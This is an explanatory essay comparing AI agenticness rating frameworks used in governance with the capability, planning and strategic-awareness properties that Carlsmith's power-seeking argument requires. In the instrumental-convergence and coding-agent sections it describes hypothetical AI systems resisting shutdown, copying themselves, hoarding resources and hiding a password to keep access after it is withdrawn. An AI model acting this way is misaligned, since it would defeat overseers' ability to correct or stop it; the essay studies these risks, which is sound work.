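# Agenticness ratings and the properties that AI power-seeking arguments require

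## Two uses of the word "agentic"

In artificial intelligence, "agentic" describes a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions without a person specifying each step. Researchers in AI governance treat agenticness as a matter of degree and propose scales for rating it, so that developers, customers and regulators can match safeguards to systems. Researchers concerned with catastrophic risk use the word and its relatives when they argue that some advanced AI systems may seek power over people because power would help them reach their goals. That argument applies only to agents of a particular kind. A system rated highly on the governance scales may or may not be an agent of that kind, which is easy to overlook because both groups use the same vocabulary.

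In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed how researchers evaluate agents and found no standard meaning for "agent", a term computer scientists have used in disparate ways since the 1970s. The companies that sell agents also define them differently. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which describes what a customer can hand over. Anthropic's definition is based on control over the steps, with the language model directing its own process and tool use.

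### One coding agent, two descriptions

Many companies were buying coding agents in 2026. A programmer using one types a request, such as fixing a bug that makes a payment page time out. The agent searches the code, edits files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. When the tests pass, it proposes the change for a colleague to approve or, if the customer has enabled this, deploys it without approval.

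A risk assessor at a bank considering the product would describe it by its work and its access. The assessor would ask which jobs it finishes reliably, whether it can write to the code that runs payments, whether it holds a password for the customer database, and who approves its changes and has time to read them. The contract, the settings and a few weeks of trials would answer most of these questions. The assessor worries about a deleted table, a leaked key, or a security hole that nobody notices for months. Competition could make such a hole more likely. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine coding systems that work fast but occasionally introduce serious flaws, and firms that drop human review because they think a rival already has.

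A theorist of AI catastrophe would ignore much of that and ask whether the agent chooses its actions by predicting their consequences. The theorist would also ask whether the agent's model of the world covers only the code or also includes the company, the servers it runs on and the people who can stop it. A third question is whether the agent aims to build a payment page that works or only to pass the tests.

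The last question matters because *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) distinguishes misaligned behaviour from incompetence. Unintended behaviour is "misaligned", in Carlsmith's sense, only when the fault lies in the system's objectives. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation. Deleting a table is ordinarily incompetence. If the coding agent hid a copy of its password so that it could carry on after the bank withdrew its access, that would be closer to theft. The assessor would log both as incidents, and the deleted table might well cost the bank more.

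Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because a capable agent that sought power would work against people's efforts to correct the first failure, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but doesn't oppose the cleanup. A crude script with the database password might therefore frighten the assessor but hardly interest the theorist, who might worry more than the assessor about a very capable planner that can only post suggestions in a chat window.

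### The model and the deployed system

The two descriptions differ partly because they are often about different objects. The model is the trained network, while the deployed system is the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and human checks. Different people may be responsible for each. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the model developer, who trains the network and so broadly sets its capabilities; the system deployer, who builds a product around it; and the user, who gives it a particular job. In their example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI trained the underlying model, GPT-4, and connected it to tools. Another company wrote the app's standing instructions and the email template for invitations, and a customer told the app which meetings to arrange.

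How agentic an AI system is can depend heavily on what is built around its model. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) observes that language models are not particularly agentic on their own, but that developers can embed them in larger systems that take an objective in ordinary language, have the model draw up a plan, carry it out automatically and revise it as results come in. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that a single underlying model's profile in agenticness ratings "may vary hugely" with its environment and the tools built around it. They contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. The same model could be used in both. They therefore see a case for reassessing agents regularly and for each deployment, and leave open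 when a modified agent has become a different one.

In the bank's case, an administrator could make a closely supervised assistant largely independent by changing a few settings. This would change the agent's affordances, meaning what the deployment lets it do, but not the underlying network. Much of the agent's propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has the choice, would presumably stay the same too, although a model's behaviour does shift with its instructions and surroundings.

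The difference between the ratings and the theorist's properties is not simply that the ratings concern the deployed system and the properties concern the model. Carlsmith's notion of planning does not require any particular opportunities for action, so a system that can only answer questions may qualify, which suggests that planning is a property of the model. But Carlsmith also describes a company that automates its chief executive's planning with several modules. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, and another checks whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. The combined system aims at long-term earnings even if no single module does, so an evaluator who tested each module separately could miss the planning.

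### Why many goals would make power useful

The theorist's concern begins with an argument in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). A system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal can, for nearly any goal, do more if it keeps running and has more resources. It therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, even if its designers gave it no such aims and the goal itself is harmless. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't win games if it is switched off, so unless its designers are very careful, a sufficiently powerful one will resist being unplugged, copy itself to other machines and take resources that belong to others. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and says that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a designer might be able to remove them.

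Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else. Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The candidates include surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, reasoning better, and acquiring technology and resources.

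Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests an urge, and he used filing a tax return as a counterexample. Hardly anyone feels a drive to file one, but people with quite different ambitions do it because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with what they care about. An observer who knew nothing about a person's ambitions could still reasonably guess that they file a tax return.

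But the guess holds only if there is a tax office, the person knows about it, and filing leaves them better off than not filing. Bostrom attaches similar conditions to the thesis about machines. The argument for self-preservation assumes that the agent has a goal extending some way into the future. More intelligent agents are more likely to notice instrumental reasons. Acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to get or use them, and software that can duplicate itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy. Even when the reasons apply and the agent recognises them, we can't tell from them which specific actions it will take.

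These conditions matter for the coding agent. If its only goal is to fix one bug this afternoon, it has little to gain from still existing next year. But a modest goal is not a complete safeguard. Bostrom imagines an agent that maximises its expected success at making just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking the count and acquiring the means to check it again, as long as this had no downside and no other action looked better.

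As Tarsney notes, neither Omohundro nor Bostrom used the word "power" much, but later writers used it to cover most of the items on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. Carlsmith defines power, roughly, as whatever would be useful in a given environment to many kinds of agent with many different objectives. Examples include money, computing resources, influence over people and continued operation. What counts as power depends on the environment. For the bank's coding agent, it might be a password, a larger computing budget, or permission to put changes live without review.

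On this definition, the claim that power is useful is close to a truism, as Carlsmith admits. A proponent must still show that a particular system, in its actual situation, would gain more from acquiring power than it would lose by trying, and that it is the sort of system that would recognize this and act on it. Carlsmith therefore confines the argument to systems that combine advanced capability, planning and an understanding of what power would bring. Some philosophers also doubt the general claim. Tarsney, who defends a version of it, concludes that it contains an element of truth but may be of limited use for predicting agents' behavior, except where an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

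### Implication, evidence and cause

Suppose the coding agent gets a high rating for working without supervision, and someone concludes that it is therefore more of a power-seeking risk. They might be assuming that working without supervision implies a greater risk, is evidence of one, or causes one.

A rating implies a property if nothing could receive the rating without having the property. For example, being a grandmother implies being a mother, and we don't need to survey grandmothers to know this. Implication is the most demanding relation, and one counterexample refutes a claim that it holds.

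A rating is evidence for a property if systems with high ratings have the property more often than systems with low ones: P(property | high rating) > P(property | low rating). A falling barometer is evidence of rain in this sense, but it doesn't cause rain, and neither would pushing the needle down. Evidence also depends on the population. A barometer carried up a mountain falls even in fine weather, because the altitude has changed. Similarly, a correlation among the agents on sale in 2026 might exist only because people tend to give the hardest jobs to the most capable models, and it could vanish if that habit changed.

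A rated feature helps to cause a property or kind of behaviour if increasing the feature, with everything else unchanged, would make that property or behaviour more likely. Deep water helps to cause drownings, but a swimming pool could record fewer drownings at its deep end if weak swimmers avoid it. Similarly, if customers give the widest permissions only to the AI agents that have behaved best, wide permissions might contribute to agents occasionally stealing passwords and still be a sign of a well-behaved model across the market as a whole.

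The difference between evidence and cause already arises in the literature on ratings. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, want ways to measure agency, partly so that researchers can tell when it causes harm and when it is merely correlated with harm. They also discuss an experiment in which more reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, could make a language model more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth or avoiding shutdown. They reason that such training plausibly makes a model more agentic, and they count the result as some evidence that greater agency can go together with such goals. This wording is suitably careful, because the training might have produced both the agency and the expressed goals without either causing the other. They add that expressing a goal differs from pursuing it.

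Which relation matters depends on the decision. An evaluator with fifty agents and time to examine only five needs just evidence to decide where to look first. The bank's administrator, deciding whether to withdraw the agent's permission to deploy changes, needs to know about causes. A regulator who wanted to classify every system above a certain score as a potential power-seeker would need implication, or would have to accept that the rule would misclassify some systems.

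### What the ratings were for

The ratings were mostly designed to inform other decisions. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agentic system causes. Their opening example is an assistant that is asked to get supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model developer could have made the system more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have declined to give it a payment card. Shavit and colleagues want agreed practices that would show which of these parties fell short. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want oversight that is proportionate to what an agent can do. Chan and colleagues address a wider range of concerns, from slow social harms, such as a rent-setting algorithm that may have pushed up housing costs across the United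 States, to the gradual surrender of collective decisions to machines, and they insist throughout that humans remain responsible.

These papers do address the theorist's concern. Chan and colleagues discuss convergent instrumental goals by name, with money as their example. Shavit and colleagues mention that an agent with an instrumental goal of self-preservation might interfere with its own shutdown or copy its code beyond its operator's reach, and they state that their recommended practices are not enough to deal with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. But they raise these dangers in the text around the scale and did not design the scale to detect them. That is a reasonable choice for a tool meant to help decide who should have checked the booking. Anyone who wants to infer a catastrophic risk from a rating therefore has to supply the argument connecting the two.

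## How governance frameworks rate agenticness

Researchers usually rate agenticness on several scales, because an agent can be strong in one respect and weak in another. They disagree about which scales to use. Some scales measure what a system can do, others what its owners allow it to do, and a few describe how its behaviour looks from outside.

### Achieving goals with little supervision

For Shavit and colleagues, a system is more agentic the better it can adapt as it pursues complex goals, the more complex the environments it can handle, and the less direct supervision it needs. They divide agenticness into four components and give an example of each:

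- **Goal complexity** is how hard the goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law has more of it than a classifier that only sorts the same questions by subject.
- **Environmental complexity** concerns the settings in which the system succeeds, such as whether they cross several fields, involve several parties, last a long time or call for several tools. A program that plays any board game expertly beats one that plays only chess.
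- **Adaptability** is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff have more of it than an automated service that follows fixed rules.
- **Independent execution** is how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with little human intervention. A car that drives itself in certain circumstances has more of it than an ordinary car.

These ratings are comparative and have no numbered levels, so an assessor could call the coding agent more adaptable than a script but couldn't say by how much. The ratings also depend on success, so an agent that a careless customer leaves running all night gets no credit for independent execution unless it completes the job.

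Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from consciousness, moral status and self-motivation. They generally have in mind systems that pursue goals defined by people rather than their own. They also assume that an agentic system "can be modeled as having goals", and they count following a user's instructions as a goal. A high score therefore can't show that a system has goals of its own, because the rater assumes a goal and normally takes it from the user.

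They also separate agenticness from performance on a given task and from the generality of a system's capabilities, although they expect improvements in either to "unlock" agency in some contexts. This separation is hard to maintain because goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve, and the board-game program seems to differ from the chess program in its generality. Perhaps they mean that skill and breadth are not enough to make a system highly agentic. A model could pass every law exam and still have little agenticness overall if it only answered the questions it was given.

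### Acting without detailed instructions

Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, "particularly in combination", but they do not say where agency begins. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it is designed or trained to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

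Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, reads the papers, looks through the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the searching itself. The user no longer has to specify which papers are relevant, and may not be able to specify them.

Two of these definitions are broader than a reader might expect. The words "as if" allow an observer to call a system goal-directed based on its behaviour alone. A thermostat, for example, acts as if someone had designed it to keep a room at 20 degrees. The clause about predictions would also seem to give some credit for long-term planning to a climate model that forecasts a century ahead but does not plan.

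Chan and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from agency and closest to directness of impact. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues call these robots autonomous but say they lack agency. The same robots would score fairly high on Shavit and colleagues' scale of independent execution.

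### Numbered levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel came closer to measuring agenticness by defining levels from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. They adapted the autonomy levels from the scale for self-driving cars. The table below paraphrases three of the dimensions. The "principal" is the person or group the agent acts for.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
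| 1 | One automated task; the rest under direct oversight | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
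| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Many subgoals to balance and sequence, some of them hard | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | All tasks, without oversight | All of the above, plus generating its own goals and interpreting vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a complex goal to a large maze with many choices at each junction. Turning off a light is a simple goal, and choosing the right interest rate for a country is a complex one. Constraints add complexity, because achieving something without causing a particular side effect is harder than just achieving it. As a rough measure of complexity, they suggest comparing the number of steps in a plan with the number people need for similar tasks.

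The top level of goal complexity differs in kind from the levels below it. An agent at level 4 handles a difficult goal, while an agent at level 5 also generates its own goal structures. Shavit and colleagues left self-set goals out of their concept, so a reader who sees "high goal complexity" in a report needs to know which scale the rater used.

Efficacy, the fourth dimension, is an agent's ability to change its environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it by combining the extent of the agent's impact with the kind of environment it acts in. In a simulated environment, an operator can often reset what the agent has done. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people. In a physical environment, it acts directly on tangible objects.

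| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The numbers follow a simple rule. Let $I$ be the impact, from 1 for constrained to 3 for comprehensive, and let $V$ be the environment, from 1 for simulated to 3 for physical. For any agent that can act at all, the efficacy level is

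$$E = I + V - 1.$$

Total control of a simulated world (3 + 1 − 1) and slight influence on the physical world (1 + 3 − 1) both rate level 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe these levels as heuristics for judging a system in advance. They say the weights may need adjusting for particular uses and that speed, scale or reversibility could be added as dimensions.

Another difficulty is classifying the environment of the bank's coding agent. When the agent puts code live on the payment system without approval, no person checks the action before it takes effect, so the environment is not mediated. Real money moves, so it is not simulated either. But the agent handles no tangible objects, so two careful assessors could reasonably choose different columns.

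### Autonomy as a permission

The autonomy levels in the first of these tables combine how much an agent can do with how much oversight remains. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates the two, defining autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. A developer can then choose the level while keeping the model, tools and environment fixed. The paper illustrates this by describing how one imaginary agent would handle the same request at five levels. The request is to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

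At level 1 (L1) the user is an operator who plans the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At L2 the user is a collaborator who might give the agent the reading, do the data analysis themselves, and take over the agent's work at any point. At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work but asks the user which literature to examine more closely. At L4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it needs something like a password or a signature on a consequential step. At L5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch while the agent produces the whole report.

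Since the model is the same throughout, a high level on this scale indicates little about ability. Feng and colleagues define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, with "intention" covering any impetus to act. They illustrate how agency differs from autonomy with an agent that can use only a calculator but processes figures all day without supervision, which gives it high autonomy and low agency. A second agent has more agency because it has many tools, but less autonomy because it keeps asking for feedback.

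The "user" in these levels can also be another AI agent, so the levels measure human oversight only when the user is human. An agent could be rated L1 because a second program directs its every step, even though no person watches either of them.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate. An evaluator would run the agent on test tasks without help, then allow approvals, then consultation, and so on until its success rate passed a threshold. The least human involvement needed to pass would set the agent's level. The level would therefore depend partly on ability. An agent might fail without help because its developers made it wait for approval or because it isn't good enough, and the test could assign the same level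 in both cases.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using two scales. Its framework comes from ExxonMobil and extends the company's process for reviewing AI projects.

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceives or does simple reasoning when called | Performs single tasks when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Gives advice that people carry out |
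| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes tasks that people define | Carries out workflows under supervision, with approval, reversal or other safeguards |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues set goals within fixed limits; nobody approves each step |
| 5 | Runs, monitors and adapts entire operations | Makes decisions alone within policies that people set in advance |

Reviewers then choose an allowed level, no higher than the capability level, by considering the possible harm, whether people could reverse it, and who would answer for it. ExxonMobil rated a system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data at C4 but runs it at A3, because an unchecked repair could corrupt downstream data. It rated an adviser for oil-field engineers at C3 but runs it at A2, where the system only makes recommendations, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment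 is down the well.

Zheng and colleagues rate the system as a whole. Each sub-agent in the drilling-data system reaches only C3, but the combination reaches C4 because a supervising module breaks a request to "find and fix data gaps" into steps and passes them to the right sub-agents. Under this framework, the bank's administrator could raise the coding agent's allowed autonomy without changing its capability rating, and a reader of the file would see which of the two had changed.

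### The dimensions side by side

Lassiter and Bent collected tests for five dimensions of agenticness: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistency of memory, context and intent over time). One straightforward test measures robustness to faults. An evaluator runs a set of tasks normally, runs them again with broken tools or error messages, and divides the second success rate by the first, capping the result at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

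Other dimensions are harder to define precisely. For autonomy alone, Lassiter and Bent list four kinds of scale, based on the tasks an agent can perform, the AI's role, the user's role, and whether a person must approve an action or may merely stop it. For goal-directed behaviour, they include a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that scores purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence from 0 to 4. The foresight scale runs from purely reactive choices to reliable forecasts of what would happen under several alternatives. It probably comes closest, of all the scales here, to measuring whether a system chooses actions by predicting their consequences. The top score for volition requires sustained, self-directed agency, which is close to the self-motivation that Shavit and colleagues excluded.

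In the table below, "ability" means what a system can do, "permission" means what its deployment lets it do, and "behaviour" means how an observer would describe its conduct. Each label gives a definition's main emphasis, though several definitions combine more than one of these categories.

| What the scale covers | Shavit and colleagues | Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Lassiter and Bent | Autonomy frameworks |
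|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult or many-step goals | Goal complexity: ability | Long-term planning: ability | Goal complexity: ability | Temporal coherence: behaviour | Capability level (Zheng and colleagues): ability |
| Breadth of tasks and settings | Environmental complexity: ability | None | Generality: ability | Within learning and adaptation | None |
| Novelty and gaps in instructions | Adaptability: ability | Underspecification: ability | Within top level of goal complexity | Learning and adaptation: ability | None |
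| Working without people | Independent execution: ability | Directness of impact: permission | Autonomy: ability | Autonomy: ability | User's role (Feng and colleagues) and allowed autonomy (Zheng and colleagues): permission |
| Effect on the world | None | None | Efficacy: permission | Environmental interaction: ability | None |
| Pursuit of an objective | None | Goal-directedness: behaviour | None | Goal-directed behaviour: behaviour | None |

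Every framework covers working without people, but their definitions differ more in this row than in any other. If the bank let a mediocre coding agent deploy changes unchecked, Feng and colleagues would give it a high level, while Shavit and colleagues would lower its rating for the jobs it failed. Efficacy and directness of impact are also easy to confuse. A program that switches on a lamp without asking anyone has a fully direct impact but almost no efficacy.

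### Ratings in use

The AI Agent Index is a public database that uses definitions like these to decide which agents to list. Its first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), used the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues to select 67 systems and excluded any that were not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), lists 30 agents that met new criteria by the end of 2025. Each had to show autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality, but goal-directedness was no longer a separate criterion.

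The thresholds used in practice are much less demanding than the definitions. Staufer and colleagues describe goal complexity as pursuing high-level objectives, such as "make money", through long-term planning. An agent passed if it could accept a task without step-by-step instructions and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, such as running a search, opening a page and saving a note. For environmental interaction, an agent needed write access to a computer and a choice of tools. These tests are sensible for a catalogue compiled without experiments, because annotators can apply them using public documents. However, an agent's entry in the Index does not show that it can pursue a goal like making money through long-term planning.

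Staufer and colleagues also had to translate between scales. They required at least level 3 autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which they equated with L2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The match is doubtful, because a level 3 agent does most tasks independently and needs input only on critical decisions. That sounds more like an agent that consults its user (L3) than one that shares the work (L2). An error of one level hardly matters when choosing agents for a database, but it would matter if a regulator attached legal duties to the levels.

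Most of the products span several levels. Chat assistants generally run at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 to L5. Agents that businesses build for their own workflows are usually at L1 or L2 during design but often reach L3 to L5 once deployed. ChatGPT Agent covers L2 to L4. Staufer and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, not independent volition. The AI Agent Index website reports, under *Further Details*, that developers disclose a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy.

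Other frameworks use ratings to decide which safeguards a system needs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores each system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. Five concern what the system may do: its autonomy, the scope of its decisions, its authority to act, the systems it can reach, and its control over other agents. Four concern the damage that could follow: how many people a failure would affect, whether it could be reversed, how far errors compound, and how sensitive the data is. The other three cover memory, harm from accumulated information, and the routes by which data can leave.

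The scores place the system in one of three risk tiers. Tier 1 calls for measures such as documentation and audit logs, Tier 2 adds others such as a kill switch, and Tier 3 may require outside validation and board approval. A system at L5 on the scale from Feng and colleagues goes straight into Tier 3. Assessors also complete a checklist of six properties of agency, including whether the system pursues a goal and adapts to feedback. The answers serve as background information and don't affect the tier, which depends on permissions and consequences.

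Judging by published summaries, Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI doesn't score agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the framework on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four "dimensions", which are duties for organisations: assessing and bounding risks upfront, making humans meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls, and enabling end users to take responsibility. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the responsible authority issued an updated version on 20 May 2026.

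### Why a single total loses information

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present each system as a profile of four separate levels. Adding the levels into one agenticness score out of 20 would give very different systems the same score. A floodgate controller that runs unsupervised might get 5 for autonomy, 4 for efficacy, and 1 each for goal complexity and generality, for a total of 11. A brilliant policy adviser that can only send memos to a minister might get 1, 2, 4 and 4, which is also 11. Yet the controller needs a manual override, while the adviser needs a reader who can tell good advice from bad. With six levels per scale, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible profiles but only 21 possible totals, and 140 profiles add up to 11.

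Adding the ratings also assumes that one more level of autonomy matters equally everywhere, though it presumably matters more in a power station than in a simulated game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves argue that full autonomy is undesirable unless the agent's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are robustly aligned and significantly limited, but a regulator who kept only the total couldn't apply that rule.

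Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, similarly criticize fixed risk categories. Lawyers ask who is responsible for a failure, engineers ask how independently the system operates, and ethicists ask whether it should have the right to decide. A single label obscures the differences between these questions. They would track decision authority, process autonomy and accountability separately. In their example, a financial algorithm with high process autonomy has limited authority if it only flags possible fraud for a person to review, but it needs stronger safeguards if it declines transactions itself.

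Engin and Hand still want categories, provided that people can move the thresholds. They cite credit scoring, where lenders adjust their cut-offs as the economy changes. Lenders can also check credit scores against who repaid, and change the weights if the scores predict badly. None of the rating frameworks above has weights fitted to an outcome in this way.

Liu and colleagues recognise that an average can hide a serious risk. Under their rules, a single 3 puts a system in Tier 3. Their example is a decision-support tool with an average of only 1.42, which lands in Tier 3 because it may handle regulated data. In fact, the average never affects the result under the rules as written. A system with all 1s is in Tier 1, a system whose highest score is 2 is in Tier 2, and a system with any 3 is in Tier 3. Apart from the adjustment for autonomy level, the tier is just the maximum:

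$$\text{tier} = \max(d_1, d_2, \dots, d_{12}).$$

Taking the maximum is more cautious than averaging, but it discards information. The decision-support tool, with one score of 3, is in the same tier as a self-directed agent with four scores of 3. Taking the maximum also means that a single judgement can change the tier. Liu and colleagues list subjective scoring as a main limitation, and one of their examples illustrates it. They give agents that make purchases and payments a 1 for authority to act, although in their rubric that score is only for systems that read or advise. Full authority over transactions is a 3 under the rubric, which would have moved these agents from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

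Carlsmith's version of the argument about power-seeking requires advanced capability, planning and an understanding of power in the same system, so whether it applies to a system depends on the weakest of the three. Neither a sum nor a maximum of the property scores suits this argument, because a sum lets plenty of one property make up for the complete absence of another, and a maximum can be high because of one property alone.

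## The properties that power-seeking arguments require

Carlsmith's argument has six premises. The three properties all appear in the first, and the later premises are about systems that have all three, which Carlsmith calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. In outline, he argues that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
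3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and will together do, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
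6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the probability that all six are true. In 2021 Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and all six together about 5%. This implies a probability of roughly 8% (0.05 ÷ 0.65) for the other five, given the first. A year later he raised the overall figure to more than 10%. On either estimate, someone certain that APS systems were coming could still think a catastrophe unlikely.

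### Advanced capability

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that "grant significant power in today's world" when done at an advanced level. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system doesn't have to be good at everything, so one that excels at hacking but writes poorly might qualify. A champion chess program would not, because winning at chess doesn't give anyone much power. Several smaller systems can jointly qualify if together they could almost fully automate the tasks.

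Carlsmith acknowledges that which tasks give a system power depends on society and technology, and can change with them. An AI that hacked better than any human would gain much less from hacking if every bank had an equally good AI defending its network. How a system uses its abilities also matters. He is less worried by a system that is great at hacking but poor at writing if it tries to gain power through journalism.

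Carlsmith deliberately set the threshold low. It does not require human-level AI or superintelligence, and he says he is erring on the side of "necessary" rather than "sufficient" for riskiness, so some systems above it might pose little threat even in large numbers. His preferred threshold would be machines that do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he thinks the danger could arise before machines reach that point.

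### Agentic planning

A system engages in agentic planning if it makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Carlsmith's standard examples are human, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. The planner uses a model of what its possible actions would cause to choose actions whose outcomes score well by its criteria. Carlsmith prefers the word "planning" to "trying" because people readily say that a microwave is trying to warm their food, but hardly anyone would say that it is planning to.

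The system can use any algorithm, as long as it is close enough to this description for us to predict its behaviour as we predict a human planner's. If we know that a traveller wants to be in San Francisco tomorrow and understands how long the drive takes, we can predict that they will look at flights. Carlsmith expects the same kind of inference to work for an agentic planner.

An agentic planner can lack many of the properties people associate with artificial agents. It does not need an explicit objective function, meaning a formula inside it that scores outcomes. It does not need to maximise expected utility, meaning always choose the option with the highest probability-weighted value. Its objectives can be complicated and short-term, and can vary with circumstances. It doesn't have to learn after deployment or be able to modify itself. It may plan only when someone gives it a task, and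 have no aims in between. A coding agent that starts work when a programmer files a ticket, and keeps no memory of it after closing it, could therefore be an agentic planner.

A system that only answers questions can count as planning in Carlsmith's sense, but one that merely generates plans does not. The distinction depends on how the system produces its output. Suppose two chatbots give a shopkeeper the same business plan, word for word. One chose its words because it predicted that they would make the shop profitable, which is its objective. The other was trained on thousands of business plans and produced the text that usually follows such a request. Only the first is planning in this sense, and the shopkeeper can't tell them apart by reading their output. Carlsmith similarly notes that the outputs of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, need not reveal whether it does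 something like planning to produce them.

Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an agentic planner. He also counts MuZero, which plans its moves using a learned model of each game, and, as far as he understands them, various self-driving cars. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill don't qualify. He is undecided about AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft with long and flexible strategies but may not represent their long-term consequences. Agentic planning is therefore not a very demanding requirement, since a program that only plays Go can meet it, but it can be hard to tell from the outside whether a system plans in this way.

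### Strategic awareness

Carlsmith's next condition is strategic awareness. A planner has it if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. As a rough test, it should be able to predict what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, about as well as a human could. AlphaGo fails because its model of the world covers only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail too, though he had not looked into them closely. They combine route-finding on a map with short-term predictions of traffic, neither of which would help with such predictions.

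The system must also use this knowledge when it plans. For example, an office assistant could have a language model that can write a good essay on why an AI might resist shutdown, but a separate module that plans all the assistant's actions using only calendar data. This assistant would pass the rough test in conversation but would not be strategically aware in Carlsmith's sense.

A system can have any one of the three properties to a much greater extent than the others. For example, AlphaGo plans without understanding power, and a language model might know a great deal about power without planning anything. Tarsney thinks it is far from obvious that a system with enough cognitive ability must be agentic at all.

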